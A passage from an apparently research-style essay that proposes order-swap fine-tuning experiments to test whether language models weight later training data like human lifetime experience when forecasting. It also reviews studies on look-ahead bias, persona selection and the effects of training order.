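If a model extrapolates because it imitates financial writers who do, the order of its training data should not matter, and its forecasts should follow the writers' forecasts more than the events. A model trained on writers who expected every boom to end should predict reversals. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tunes differently pretrained models on the same sets of instructions, a method that could show whether such a habit comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. A bias from pretraining should persist whichever set the model is fine-tuned on, while a bias from fine-tuning should vary with the set. Pretraining mattered more for the cognitive biases in that study.

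The frequency explanation requires only that the training data contain much more text about some events than others, even if nobody in the data makes forecasts. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models chose between conflicting claims in their prompts. They consistently preferred some kinds of source, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the probability a model gives to a statement reflects how often people write it. This matches how often the event happens only if people report events without bias. Newspapers write more about crashes than about quiet days, so a model that learns from how often events are mentioned could overestimate the risk of a crash.

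A Bayesian forecaster would treat five copies of one report as a single piece of evidence, while simple counting would treat them as five. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared paraphrases of the same document with distinct documents, using prompts that contained conflicting documents. For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases lost influence faster than distinct documents did, as Bayes' rule would suggest. For smaller models, paraphrases sometimes had more influence than distinct documents. These prompt experiments left the weights unchanged, so they don't show how repetition works in training.

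The character explanation, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer then makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer. This would explain why a model trained on outdated bird names may also give 38 as the number of US states. It would also explain why training prompts that explicitly ask for bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can keep that behaviour from spreading, since following a request is not a sign of malice.

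By the same logic, a model fine-tuned to talk like a worried saver from the 1970s would forecast high inflation because such a saver would. If so, adding "answer as a worried saver" to every training prompt should mostly prevent the model from forecasting high inflation when a prompt lacks that instruction. Stevanović's results for models playing older and younger economists show how much a character can change a forecast without any further training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

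### What a good Bayesian prediction leaves open

Of the four, the Bayesian explanation has the most impressive evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who built controlled tasks whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. The predictions of small models with the same general design as ChatGPT came very close to those probabilities. Wu accepts that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in such tasks, but denies that training itself must therefore be Bayesian.

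The two processes are quite different. A Bayesian update of the weights would start with a probability for every possible setting of them, then multiply each by how well that setting predicts the new example. Gradient descent keeps a single setting and moves it a little. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but gradient steps generally don't. Suppose the one-number learner starts at 5 percent with a learning rate of 0.5. If it sees 2 and then 8, it ends at 5.75, and if it sees 8 and then 2, it ends at 4.25. A Bayesian who takes both numbers as readings of one fixed rate gives the same answer either way. (Gradient descent can match this in special cases, for instance when the learning rate shrinks so that every example counts equally.)

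Wu also shows that a correct probability doesn't guarantee correct use. Two programs might have to learn whether a hidden rule flips a digit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, or leaves it alone. After one example, both report the right rule with certainty. One then applies the rule to new digits, while the other always leaves them alone and so fails whenever the rule is to flip. The reported probabilities alone wouldn't reveal this difference. A language model could likewise give a recession a 70 percent chance and then write a company budget that assumes steady growth.

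Another issue is that a model trained only on text learns about events through reports. Wu compares this to what Hume called education, where people come to believe an idea because others repeat it. Wu cites a study by Paik and colleagues in which what text-only models learned about the colours of objects matched the text more closely than it matched human judgments. Bayes' rule can't correct this by itself, because a learner can't use the rule alone to determine whether it is sampling the world or what people say about the world. For example, someone who applied the rule perfectly to newspaper reports could still expect too many crashes.

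### Forecasts from a model that knows the ending

A model given the economic figures for late 2008 may make a gloomy forecast because its training data included what happened in 2009. This look-ahead bias can look like forecasting skill or like pessimism learned from an earlier crisis.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that nobody can separate skill from recall using a model's answers about events in its training data, because any forecast is consistent with both. They asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0 percent for quarters after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff of October 2023, it was right 40 percent of the time, but this covers only a handful of quarters.

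Even if the instruction had lowered the score, the test would have been inconclusive, because the model might have remembered the outcomes and imitated a worse forecaster. Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing the source either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, numbers, places and dates from a conference call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

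*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to detect the problem without knowing the right forecast. The researchers gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a past date, asked for a forecast one year ahead, and told it to ignore anything it knew from three years before that date onward. They then repeated the request with the same figures and instruction but said the date was February 2030. If the model obeyed, the two sets of forecasts should match. They did this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version.

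All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed, and the gaps between their forecasts under the real and fake dates were widest around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one. They interpreted the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, and gave more weight to the risk of inflation under the fake one. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no event from the forbidden period and would have seemed reasonable on their own.

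A second version of the test allowed the models to use everything up to the forecast date. They failed this too, but not necessarily because they used later information. A real forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the banking crisis, and the models know far more of the background to 2008 than to 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias, and it means that accuracy on well-documented years will overstate accuracy on future ones. The second test can't separate it from look-ahead bias, which is the use of information from after the forecast date. Qwen3 clearly did use such information in at least one case, when it justified a forecast dated August 2008 with the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

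A model could also fail the test because it responds to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by trying different fake dates, up to 2035. The forecasts usually differed much less among the fake dates than between the real and fake dates, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. The more likely cause is therefore what the models learned about the real period in training. A test of experience needs an economy that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

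### Swapping the order of a boom and a slump

Researchers could test this with an invented country whose output grows by 6 percent a year for ten years and then not at all for ten. They would write thousands of dated documents about it, such as news stories, company reports and letters, none containing a forecast. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on the boom documents followed by the slump documents, and another copy on the same documents with the slump first. They would then ask both copies to predict growth in year 21.

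Under the lifetime rule, the half of the documents that comes first gets a share of the weight equal to 0.5^(λ + 1). The forecast of the copy that trained on the boom last should therefore exceed the other copy's by

gap = 6 × (1 − 0.5^λ)

If order makes no difference, the gap and λ are both 0. A gap of 3 points means λ is 1, and a gap of 3.9 points means λ is 1.5, as it is for people and stock returns. θ is about one higher than λ. A negative gap would mean that early training has more influence than later training. This is possible because *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes a "primacy bias", in which learning one kind of data first makes a network worse at fitting what comes later. The bias is weaker in large models, so the experiment should include several sizes.

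A few additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Every run should cover many invented countries, half with the boom documents first and half with the slump documents first. Otherwise one copy would finish its training on cheerful text, and might become more optimistic about everything.
- Half of the countries should have the slump earlier by date as well. This separates a model that gives more weight to recent years from one that gives more weight to recent training.
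- Two further copies should train on nothing but booms and nothing but slumps. A model may cling to the growth rates it expected before fine-tuning, which would shrink the gap and make λ look too small. The gap between these two copies should replace the 6 in the formula.
- Each copy should go through the documents only once. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), models that repeatedly trained on documents in a fixed order began to recover each one before it came round again. A model could learn in this way that slumps follow booms.

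The most important addition is to ask for every forecast twice, once without the country's growth record and once with the full record in the prompt. A copy that trained on the slump last may predict low growth because it has forgotten the boom, and including the record would correct that. If the two copies' forecasts still differ when both have the record, the difference is much closer to the effect of experience on people. Lifetime experience influenced members of the Federal Reserve's committee even though they had access to the economic record.

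### Learning rate, repetition and narrator

A test with two halves can give a value for λ, but it can't show whether the weights follow the human curve. With the settings used earlier for the one-number learner, a constant learning rate gives a gap of 6.0 points and a rate that falls to zero gives 5.5, although they spread the weight very differently. A better test would use ten two-year periods, each randomly chosen to be a boom or a slump. Regressing the forecasts on growth in each period would then give ten weights to compare with those calculated earlier for a constant rate, a falling rate and the human rule. Those three sets of weights differ most in the last tenth of training. With 200 countries, and forecasts that scatter by about one point, the regression would estimate each weight to within 2 or 3 percentage points.

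Researchers have to vary the learning rate separately because it can create or hide an order effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured what OLMo 2 retained from documents it saw once, at different points in a training stage. Later documents had a smaller immediate effect because the learning rate was falling, but the effect remaining at the end of the stage was nearly the same for early and late documents. With such a schedule, an order-swap experiment could find a λ near zero that reflects only the developer's settings. The human estimates of λ are supposed to describe a fixed trait of people, but a model's λ would not describe such a trait if it changed whenever the schedule did.

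To test the effect of repetition, researchers could give each event one report, five exact copies of that report, or five reports by different witnesses. Unrelated text should fill the gaps so that the total length of training stays the same. Researchers should collect forecasts at several delays, because a test straight after training would not show how much the model later forgets. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that a model forgot invented facts quickly at first, but then the forgetting levelled off. After only ten presentations of a fact, the model still produced some of its main keywords 10,000 steps later.

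A test of the narrator's effect could present the same facts as a third-person report ("the mill closed in year 14"), as a citizen's memory ("I lost my job when the mill closed in year 14"), or as a memory that the Assistant recounts in its own answers. A fourth version would add to the third a prompt telling the Assistant to play a citizen. The versions should match in length and emotional tone. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from sadder wording rather than from the narrator.

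Finally, the experiment should measure more than stated forecasts. Researchers could ask the model for a town's budget and check what growth in tax revenue it assumes, or offer bets on next year's output. Bets alone would not be enough either, because Zheng's pictures moved choices while barely moving the stated probabilities. Token probabilities can also show traces of training that don't appear in a model's answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts in sequence. In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. In the median case, the statement of the fact still kept 69 percent of the gain in log probability that it had made in training.

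The table gives the predictions. Besides the four rival explanations, it includes ordinary forgetting, which would produce the same first result as experience.

| Explanation | Reverse the training order | Add exact copies of one period's reports | Change third person to first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience weighting | Forecast leans towards the period trained last, even with the record in the prompt | Leans towards the repeated period | Larger effect |
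| Ordinary forgetting | Leans towards the period trained last, but not with the record in the prompt | Repeated period is easier to recall | No change |
| Imitation | No change | No change, as the reports contain no forecasts | Little change |
| Frequency | No change | Leans towards the repeated period | No change |
| Bayesian updating | No change, as the documents carry dates | No change | Little change |
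| Character | Little change | Leans towards the outlook of the commonest voice | Large effect in the Assistant's own answers, unless the prompt assigns the role |

The imitation explanation yields few predictions here because the documents contain no forecasts for a model to copy. An extra set of documents in which the narrators make forecasts would test it directly. Half of the narrators would expect trends to continue, and the other half would expect them to reverse. A model that imitates narrators should follow whichever group it trained on, even when the events are the same. Several explanations may be partly true, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their directions.

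### The parts that researchers have already tried

No published study seems to combine these steps or to fit λ to a model's forecasts. In the closest study, *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the training examples fixed and changed only their arrangement. They randomly split a set of mathematics problems in half. In one version, one half had answers in numerals and the other had answers in words, so the halves disagreed although both were correct. In another, they added 1 to every answer in one half. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one half after the other or on both mixed.

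When the halves disagreed, the model mostly used the convention it had trained on last. In the version with the added 1, the later convention made up 87 percent of its correct answers after separate training and 41 percent after mixed training, while the number of problems it could solve hardly changed. Training on the halves separately instead of mixing them changed the share by 27 percentage points when one half used numerals and the other used words, but by only half a point when both used numerals, so order matters much more when documents contradict one another.

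The effect also depended on keeping the halves completely apart. When Chen and colleagues alternated between them in blocks, even fairly long ones, they got about the same result as with full mixing. When they went through each half in full before switching, and repeated this, the share of the later convention rose only to 49 percent. A learner with a high gain would have followed the last pass much more closely.

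Labeling each problem with its convention removed the effect almost entirely. Dates might work the same way in the invented economies, since "output grew by 6 percent in year 3" doesn't contradict "output was flat in year 14". If so, training order would make little difference to what the models recall. But Zhao and Zhu's models forgot earlier employers after chronological training even though the records were dated. And a forecast for year 21 falls outside both periods, so the dates in the training data don't determine which period it should resemble. The order-swap experiment should therefore include a version without dates.

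Chen and colleagues also found several ways for an order experiment to go wrong. Their natural data had 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so swapping the order also changed the length of the final stage. When they made the stages equal, the ranking of the orders reversed. The sign of the order effect changed three times during a single run, so measuring only at the end can mislead. Their largest order effect between two mathematical skills was 6.2 points of combined accuracy. When they repeated the whole procedure, it shrank to 1.0 and 1.5 points, in opposite directions. They estimate that a reliable comparison takes about four independent runs of each arrangement. Comparing the two orders of the boom and the slump would therefore take about eight runs, before anyone varies the learning rate, the repetition or the narrator.
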